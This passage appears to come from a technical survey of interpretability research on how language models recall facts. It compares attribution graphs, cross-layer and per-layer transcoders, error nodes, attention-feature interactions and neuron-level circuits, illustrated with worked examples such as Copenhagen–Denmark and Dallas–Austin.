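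Heads with such fixed roles may be less common in larger models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B but found much less specialisation among heads in Llama 3.1 8B. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that a head's effect depends on the subject area, especially in larger models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that memory heads and context heads can exchange roles when the conflict changes slightly.

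Paraselli and colleagues found that competition can begin earlier, at the subject token. Their prompts gave the false passage first, then the subject's name and the question. When they stopped the name's tokens from attending to the passage, the memorised answer became much more likely. Most of this increase disappeared when they repeated the experiment with the MLP outputs at the name fixed at their values from the ordinary run. The passage had therefore been weakening the MLP layers' contribution to the memorised answer.

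When asked about a building's country, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory rather than from the passage in 83.0% of cases if the building was shown in a picture, compared with 2.2% if it was named. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the model identifies a pictured building too late for the passage to suppress recall of the memorised country. Copying image vectors from later layers into the first layer, which lets the model start identifying the building earlier, reduced memorised answers almost to the level for names.

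Other kinds of conflict may arise elsewhere in the model. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines models that have learned two inconsistent answers to the same question, so no false passage is involved. It locates the conflict in a few attention heads in the last layers.

The suppression at the subject token is the most important of these results for the MLP-centred picture. In Pythia, the athlete's name alone was enough for the MLP layers to look up the sport, which suggested that the lookup runs automatically. The experiments on conflict show that earlier text can weaken the lookup, so an account of memory also has to include how that text affects the subject token's representation.

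The suppression can't be complete in every model, because SPARE nearly doubled the share of memorised answers in Llama3-8B by editing only the final position. The memorised answer may come from an earlier mention of the subject. In "iPhone was developed by Google", "iPhone" comes before "Google", so the false answer can't affect the lookup at "iPhone", and later heads can still retrieve the result. Putting the question before the passage would test this explanation. The subject token in the question could not then attend to the false statement, so the model should answer from memory more often if suppression at that token normally matters.

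## Copenhagen and Denmark: errors, missing attention and unfaithful paths

Attribution graphs built with different transcoders can show the same model recalling the same fact in different ways. *Circuit Tracing* compares two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an analogy whose answer is "Denmark". The graph built with per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the whole path collapses into features at layer 1.

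The shorter graph is easier to read, and an error node is less likely to interrupt its path. If one of the per-layer transcoders had no Copenhagen feature, the path through them would run into an error node at that layer, and nobody could trace it back to the name.

But the collapsed CLT graph also omits an interaction that appears in the per-layer graph, where the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the model works this way, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism even though it leads to the right answer. Comparing the two graphs can't establish whether the model does work this way, because the per-layer transcoders are approximations too.

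### Which layer finds Denmark?

In the CLT graph, the lookup seems to start at layer 1, although a feature that reads from that layer may write information about Denmark to much later layers. The per-layer graph suggests that the lookup may not happen in any single layer.

To illustrate with a toy model, suppose "Copenhagen" starts with a strength of 4 and "Denmark" with 0, and each of four layers adds a quarter of each signal's current strength to the other.

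| Layer | Copenhagen afterwards | Denmark afterwards | Denmark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 3.06 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 5.52 | 4.25 | 1.19 |

Disabling any one layer lowers the final strength of "Denmark" from 4.25 to 3.06, so every layer matters equally and no single layer stores the fact. A CLT could match the last column exactly with one layer 1 feature that writes 1.00, 1.00, 1.06 and 1.19 to the four layers. Its graph would not show that the later contributions depend on the earlier ones.

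The number of layers a feature writes to is also a poor guide to which layers its information comes from. *fmxcoders* (2026) examines crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained jointly across layers. Their decoder weights spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers drive each feature's activation.

### How much of the computation is error

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%. If these errors are fractions of squared length, like the error that training minimises, the error vector is about 34% as long as the true MLP output in the 18-layer model and 47% as long in Haiku.

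Errors of this size add up along a path. On the prompt about examiner interviews, the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, so error nodes supplied 39% and 63% of the influence on the answer, respectively.

Reducing reconstruction error does not always make more of the computation traceable. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe transcoders with an extra linear connection from input to output. These reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs more accurately at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were generally no better. They suspect that the connection passes on errors from earlier layers. When they trained a set of transcoders further to preserve GPT-2's predictions, the predictions became more accurate, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

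When Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but they could not trace the refusal to its origin because nearly all the attribution graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The joint review reports that error nodes block the important paths "in many cases", not only on such unusual text.

The completeness and replacement scores also do not measure whether the labels are correct. In its study of addition, *Circuit Tracing* mislabelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as one for sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the example texts. Checking the feature on every sum could catch the mistake, but such a complete check is not possible for a feature labelled "Denmark".

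### What the errors contain

If error nodes contained only features that the dictionary was too small to learn, a larger dictionary would solve the problem. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They split each error into a part that a linear map can predict from the original activation and a remainder:

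$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

Across SAEs, the linear part $Bx$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A linear probe on the activation predicted the size of the error even better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger SAEs failed mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the remainder $r$ stayed about the same size when the number of active features was similar. Engels and colleagues infer that the features still to be learned are mostly in the linear part. As a check, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were somewhat harder to label. The difference is small, so the remainder probably still contains some learnable features.

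Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the remainder can't be dismissed as noise. Some of it may come from earlier steps, since SAE reconstructions of the preceding layer's output and of the attention and MLP outputs could each predict up to about 10% of the total error at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

These results are for SAEs on the residual stream, whereas transcoders predict MLP outputs. If transcoder errors behave similarly, larger transcoders would recover some of the missing steps but leave a substantial part unexplained.

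### Are rare facts more likely to be lost?

A small Danish town is probably less likely than Copenhagen to have its own feature, because dictionaries are more likely to have features for common concepts, as Templeton and colleagues found for cities.

Because Denmark is common and the town may be rare, the dictionary would probably have a feature for "Denmark" but not for the town. The graph would then show the "Denmark" feature receiving much of its input from an error node. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model recalled the fact without a lookup, although it might have used the same lookup as for Copenhagen.

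Broader features could cover part of the gap, and Engels and colleagues did not sort their errors by how common the subject was. A direct test would build graphs for the same relation with common and rare subjects, using questions the model answers equally well, and compare the share of the attribute feature's input that comes from error nodes. Most of the best-known graphs don't allow this comparison because they use famous subjects, such as Michael Jordan, Dallas and the Eiffel Tower.

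### How the model knew that the war ended in 1945

Even a transcoder without errors would not explain why attention heads attend where they do. *Circuit Tracing* describes a test in which Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. The graph traced the choice to features for the letter B and for text that follows "(B)". It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was the right year, because that knowledge acted by directing attention to the right option.

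Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a way to fill this gap. A head's attention score depends on the vector at the position that is looking for information, $x_q$, and the vector at the position it might attend to, $x_k$. If SAEs split both vectors into features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

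$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, (d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

On the question about the war, a small set of heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active there. These features interacted with a constant bias and with end-of-prompt features for answering a multiple-choice question.

Suppose the "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on option B and contributes 3.0 to the score through the multiple-choice feature and 1.2 through the bias. If the other two options score 0, the head gives option B a weight of $e^{4.2}/(e^{4.2}+2)$, or 97%. Without the multiple-choice feature, the weight is 62%, so the head would still favour correct answers, but less strongly.

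Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to one of the wrong options, and report that the changes in Haiku's answers support it. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features on the question, but error nodes obscured the inputs from the question. The new method explains how Haiku used its knowledge of the date but not how it recalled it.

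Many chains of attention heads can connect two transcoder features in distant layers, so Kamath and colleagues instead used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to one attention layer. But edges through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, and may hold only very close to the original prompt.

One of their other examples suggests that checking a fact can work differently from recalling it. When they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found no clear sign that it first recalled the colour and then compared it with "yellow". Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when the two clashed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Part of the link between banana and yellow therefore appears to be in attention weights. However, earlier MLP layers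 could have added the colour at "banana" in a form that the heads could compare with the stated colour.

Such roles may not hold on other prompts. An article published on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, introduces HeadVis, a tool for examining attention heads on many texts, and notes that a head can behave quite differently on general text than on a specific dataset. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which a head compares positions into a few readable parts in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They argue that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

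### Does the copy respond like the model?

Because the error terms make the local replacement model match the original on the prompt it was built for, *Circuit Tracing* also compared how the two models respond to a change. It altered the activity at one token in both models, with attention frozen, and measured how similar the resulting changes were in later layers.

One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, close to the minimum of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ for that angle, so the size of the change was roughly right. In a more detailed breakdown, the similarity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of disturbance.

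The match became much worse over several layers, especially in size. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the original model rescales its vectors after a disturbance and the copy does not. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs on direction. Larger CLTs did slightly worse than smaller ones, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs better.

These results are compatible with the successful interventions on Texas or Michael Jordan, which were mainly tests of whether an answer or another group of features became stronger or weaker. There is therefore stronger evidence that Texas features help produce "Austin" than for any claim about how much of the effect passes through a given layer.

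### Why sparsity can favour the wrong path

The collapse of the Copenhagen chain may be a consequence of how researchers train CLTs. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand so that they knew its true mechanism. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer make the comparisons:

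$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both pairs differ, two of the first four neurons output 1 and the final neuron outputs 1. If only one pair differs, the final neuron outputs 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features, including one for each of the four inputs that give a positive answer, acted as a lookup table and wrote the final result directly. Per-layer transcoders found the true second step. A researcher who saw only the CLT would conclude that the network goes from input to answer in one step, but removing the connection between the network's layers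 breaks it.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, which grows more slowly than their number. Suppose an active feature has an activation of 1 and writes vectors of length 1 to four layers, and the constants $\lambda$ and $c$ are both 1. Its combined length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so its penalty is $\tanh 2 = 0.96$. Four features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of $4 \tanh 1 = 3.05$. One Copenhagen feature that also writes about Denmark in later layers therefore has a much lower penalty than a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features.

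In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found the pattern this argument predicts. Their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while comparably trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. On several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the positive contributions in CLT graphs came from layers 0 and 1, while with per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across the layers. Merging true repetitions would also shift activity towards early layers, so these measurements can't show how much of the shift is misleading.

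Lange and colleagues' most detailed case is the MIT software licence, which Gemma can reproduce word for word. Just before the word "sell" in the licence, the per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts, and reversing them made the model predict "selling". Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, which suggested pure memorisation. The per-layer graph suggested instead that the model combines ordinary grammar with a small memorised correction. The same ambiguity could arise when a model recalls a fact that often appeared in one fixed sentence in its training data.

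One reader of an online version argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and proposed testing the toy CLT on values other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues liked the test but replied that two different mechanisms can agree even on new inputs. Another reader thought that the CLT might simply have missed one feature in the licence example. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could even be right about the licence, in which case the intermediate step would be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

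Their preferred remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that one feature writing to four layers incurs about the same penalty as four features. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. The penalty's form may therefore not be the main cause, or the change may need further adjustments to work.

They also describe a more direct test, in which a researcher interrupts what earlier layers pass to later ones. For Copenhagen, this could mean removing the Denmark direction from the residual stream after an early layer. If later MLP layers then added less information about Copenhagen to the stream, that would show the mutual reinforcement is real.

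### Many narrow entries in place of one rule

Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. Another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread starts from a network that computes absolute values with two neurons, and argues that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs while using a different mechanism.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares a CLT with an earlier analysis of neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. The earlier study found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire found CLT features that promote large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and one that affects the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire chose the features from a graph for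 one prompt, which partly explains why they suit that prompt so well.

Sparse training favors dictionaries with few features active at once, so a dictionary may describe a general computation as many separate cases. A list of entries such as "Copenhagen → Denmark" could therefore mean that the model stores countries as key-value pairs, or it could be a transcoder's description of a computation that is less like a table lookup. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes one such alternative, in which a small MLP selects from attributes that the subject's vector already contains.

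### Do circuits recur across questions?

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, it should be much the same across examples of that task and different for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) measured both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they extracted one circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP layers and another made of individual neurons.

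| Unit of the circuit | Median share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples | Effect of removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | About as harmful as removing another task's circuit |
| Neurons | 3.9% | Much more harmful than removing another task's circuit |

The recurring heads and layers are mostly MLP layers that appear in the circuits for every task, so damage from disabling MLP layers is weak evidence that they store facts in particular. The evidence from 2023 is better because it comes from comparing token positions and measuring how many attributes disappeared from the subject's vector.

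Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that sparse features do not combine the consistency of layers with the specificity of neurons. The choice of method also affects the result. Two ways of scoring whole heads and layers produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. None of the paper's tasks involves simple recall about a named subject, so the figures may differ for questions like the one about Copenhagen.

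### The prompts that worked

All these gaps affect which graphs get published. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes and as a biased sample. They say that even in those cases, the findings capture only a small part of the mechanism. Earlier work with SAE features has a similar problem. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit alone fully reproduces the model's performance.

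A low success rate matters more because the failures probably aren't random. Graphs work best when the important steps are in MLP layers, the dictionary has the right features and attention only carries the results. Suppose that a model recalls half of its facts through MLP lookups and half through associations in attention heads, and that graphs are informative for 40% of the first half and 10% of the second. The overall success rate would be 25%, as in Haiku, but 80% of the informative graphs would show MLP lookups. Published graphs could then make MLP lookups look much more common than they are.

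Patel and colleagues reduced this bias by fixing their 100 questions about capitals in advance. But states and countries are common enough to have features of their own, and the questions all have the same form. A fairer study would include obscure subjects and many kinds of relations, and would count a graph full of error nodes as a result instead of leaving it out.

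## The same questions traced through raw neurons

An attribution graph has error nodes because a transcoder only approximates the MLP layer it replaces. A graph built from the layer's own neurons doesn't need them. Researchers adopted learned dictionaries because individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be interpretable, but several studies from 2026 dispute this. If neurons are interpretable, dictionary features for Texas or Michael Jordan refine the MLP-centred picture less than they seemed to, because much the same steps would be visible in the model's own neurons.

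### Why neuron circuits used to look so large

In earlier comparisons, circuits made of neurons needed far more units than circuits made of SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to two choices of method.

Earlier studies often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as their units. Each coordinate sums contributions from every neuron in the layer, whereas an activation belongs to a single neuron. Arora and colleagues compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates.

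To score a unit's importance, many studies used integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several intermediate activations and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the prompt and multiplies each activation by its gradient.

RelP also corrects for double counting. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input, one of which acts as a gate. Suppose the gate is 2 and the other reading is 3, so the neuron outputs 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient credits the gate with 2 × 3 = 6 and the other reading with 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits, so they add up to the neuron's output of 6.

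With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for verb agreement. Setting the other MLP neurons to their average activations preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, while setting only these 200 to their averages removed it. SAE features were no sparser. But agreement is grammatical, so this doesn't show that neurons work as well as SAE features for facts. RelP also freezes attention patterns, so a neuron graph can't be used to explain why a head attends where it does.

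### Neuron groups for Dallas and Texas

*ADAG* applies this tracing method to questions about state capitals in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It groups neurons automatically, based on how much of each neuron's activation comes from each token of the prompt and how much the neuron adds to each likely answer.

Two neurons count as similar only if both profiles match. If their inputs have a similarity of 0.9 but their effects on the answers have a similarity of only 0.1, the score is the harmonic mean:

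$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.18$$

An ordinary average would be 0.5. Negative similarities count as zero, which helps separate neurons that promote an answer from neurons that suppress it.

The procedure sorted the neurons from all the questions into 64 groups, which language models then labelled. One group, "Dallas Texas", contains neurons for both the city and the state. A human grouping of the neurons for the Dallas question had separate groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and two for locations. These human-made groups closely resemble the supernodes in the transcoder graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B.

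The next table gives the model's top answers after setting one automatic group to zero. The starting values for Sacramento and Atlanta are approximate because they come from runs where removing a group had almost no effect.

| Right answer and its starting probability | Group set to zero | Top answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, 96.5% | "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
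| Austin, 96.5% | "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Sacramento, about 93% | "Los Angeles California" | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% |
| Sacramento, about 93% | "Capital city first token" | California 87.1%, CA 3.8% |
| Atlanta, about 34% | "Georgia Savannah" | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5%, Columbia 4.9% |
| Atlanta, about 34% | "Capital city first token" | Georgia 96.5%, GA 0.8% |

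With the capital group removed, the model gave only the answer to the first step, as Gemma did when its "capital" features were reversed. Removing "Dallas Texas" mostly had the opposite effect. Atlanta is the capital of Georgia, and "Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", so the model still seemed to look for a capital but was less sure of the state.

The results are weaker evidence about the bridge entity. Because the group mixes Dallas with Texas, removing it could weaken both the path through Texas and any direct association between Dallas and Austin. "Austin" also remained the most likely answer after the removal, and removing the California group hardly affected "Sacramento". The groups may miss many of the relevant neurons, or the model may be able to reach the answer in other ways.

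### Neurons and transcoder features on the same 100 questions

After recovering the bridge entity on 97 of their 100 capitals questions with transcoder features, Patel and colleagues repeated the labelling and grouping with Gemma-2-2B's raw neurons. They used the same language model and collected example texts from the same source. Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, they described the two signs separately.

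| Unit | Units per graph | Units placed in a group | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |
| Neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |

Patel and colleagues kept more neurons per graph so that the number of grouped units would be similar. They suggest that many of the ungrouped neurons have no clear concept. On the question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph has a group for Vermont. On the question about Wilmington, the neuron graph lacks the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often neuron graphs lack the bridge entity.

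Model size may partly explain the contrast with *ADAG*, since Gemma-2-2B is much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. The labels also come from different evidence. Patel and colleagues described each unit on its own, from texts that activate it and words it promotes, while *ADAG* measures what a neuron responds to and contributes on the questions themselves. This difference matters because many neurons depend on distant text. In *ADAG*'s tests on web text, the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. A neuron that matches no clear concept in general text could still have an identifiable role in a question about capitals.

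### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

Some transcoder features are close copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) call these "neuron features" and look for them in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

In these models, a neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two readings of its input and $g$ is the gate. When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so $a$ is close to $gu$. With $g = 3$, the activation is about 9 if $u = 3$ and about −9 if $u = -3$. A neuron can therefore respond to two kinds of input, one through the sum of its two reading directions and the other through their difference. Its output vector has the opposite sign in the two cases but is otherwise the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each sign as a separate unit.

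A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder matches one of these input directions and its decoder matches the same neuron's output vector. Both cosine similarities must exceed 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test. These thresholds allow angles of up to 53 or 46 degrees, so the match need not be exact, but random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never align this closely. The neuron's activation also predicts whether the feature fires, typically with an AUC of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

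The table covers some of the transcoders, measured two-thirds of the way through each model at a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Type of transcoder | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Per-layer | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Per-layer | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Per-layer | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Per-layer | 8.0% | 56.1% |
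| Llama 3.1 8B | Per-layer | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | 13.0% | 38.0% |

On average, neuron features fire over ten times as often as other features, so they make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary. They also made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one, where they made up about 38%.

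Neuron features are much rarer in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% through the middle of the model. In attribution graphs, they supply at most a third of the early nodes, and the share falls further when pruning keeps only the most influential nodes. A model assembles names and looks up attributes mainly in early and middle layers, so the overlap between features and neurons is smallest where the MLP-centred picture locates much of fact recall. Features that promote an answer, such as "say Austin", tend to be in late layers, where many of them could be single neurons.

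Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful as targets for a sparse dictionary. But the early share also depends on the transcoder's initialization and training, so a low share doesn't show that early neurons are unreadable.

### Which features recur when training is repeated

If a dictionary finds units that the model really uses, retraining it from a different random start should find them again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder both matched its own at above 0.7.

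| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Recurring features that match a neuron | Share of activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) | 13.7% |

Larger dictionaries contain many more features but few additional stable ones. The million-feature dictionary has about 22,000 stable features, close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480, which counts each neuron's positive and negative signs separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn in the layer. The figures support a weaker claim, since about half of the stable features in the largest dictionary match no neuron. JumpReLU transcoders also had a substantial number of stable features that match no neuron.

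The features that match no neuron may owe part of their direction to random initialization. In one training set-up, their encoders had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting values, while the encoders of features that match a neuron ended up almost at right angles to their starting values. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most live features moved far from their starting values whether or not they matched a neuron.

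Too little training data can also make features unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The paper also cites evidence that unstable features fall within stable groups of directions. Two dictionaries might then split the information about Texas into different features while describing the same overall signal.

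This could explain why swaps on city names work without stable features. For one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues measured a RAVEL score of 0.657 after 5 million tokens and 0.641 after 500 million. More data made features more reproducible but did not make this SAE better at separating a city's attributes.

### Where neurons win and where they lose

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether neurons could replace transcoders. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. Pruning alone gave poor results. After they trained a linear map to correct each layer's output, the pruned models' predictions were closer to the original model's than those of models with transcoders. The pruned models reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. However, the linear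 map was trained partly to match the original predictions, which gives neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained only to reconstruct outputs.

Another test measured how each layer's output responds to small changes in its input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's responses had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's. Neuron features alone gave about the same figure, while the remaining features gave about 0.05. The remaining features may help describe a layer's output without capturing how the layer computes it. In preliminary results for cross-layer transcoders, the features that write most to later layers match neurons least, which points in a similar direction. These findings add to the doubts about cross-layer graphs, such as those for Michael Jordan and Copenhagen, but the test measured only responses to small changes, not to the interventions that researchers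 used to test those graphs.

Transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 phrases from web text and chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. The chosen neurons separated text with the phrase from other text very well, with an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that activated the neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, while the text that activated the transcoder feature most strongly contained it in 75.6% of cases. The neurons responded to something that tends to accompany the phrase, whereas many transcoder features represented the phrase itself.

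"Michael Jordan" is also a two-word phrase, so this result suggests that transcoders are better at finding features for names. That is an inference, because the test didn't involve recalling facts about people. Some names do seem to have their own neurons, since Yona and colleagues found single neurons for many popular subjects in early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Having more neurons may also help. The figure for phrases rose to 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B, which divides its MLP layers into many small "experts" and uses only a few for each token.

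Transcoders can also separate the uses of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three such neurons in layer 22 were active. Transcoder features there combined two to four neurons each and had clearer meanings, and some were specific to red. Translating a word resembles recalling a simple fact about it, but this is one example from a fairly late layer.

### The dispute over whether neurons are readable

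Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) made a much broader case for neurons. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find the image-model circuit that researchers first presented as evidence of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination.

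On this view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated uses started with one use and extended to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the final neuron might think its uses were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. These shares depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Similarly, Shabalin and Piotrowski found in an automated test that neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but neurons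 did worse when the test also included weaker activations.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. Its sparsity test used one 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

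inneratom-ai then tested how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. A graph for one answer needs far fewer neurons than this, because most of them don't affect that answer. Still, the result suggests that a full account of what a large model does on each token would be very long, even if every neuron were readable.

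### Reading what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers have focused too much on what makes neurons fire. They instead looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

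The main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs, but its output is simple.

This neuron's value is readable, but its key is confusing. The neuron doesn't store either fact by itself, since earlier computation has to establish that the prompt calls for "John". It works more like the "say Austin" features, which act near the end of recall. A method that labels neurons by the texts that activate them, as Patel and colleagues mostly did, could easily miss this role.

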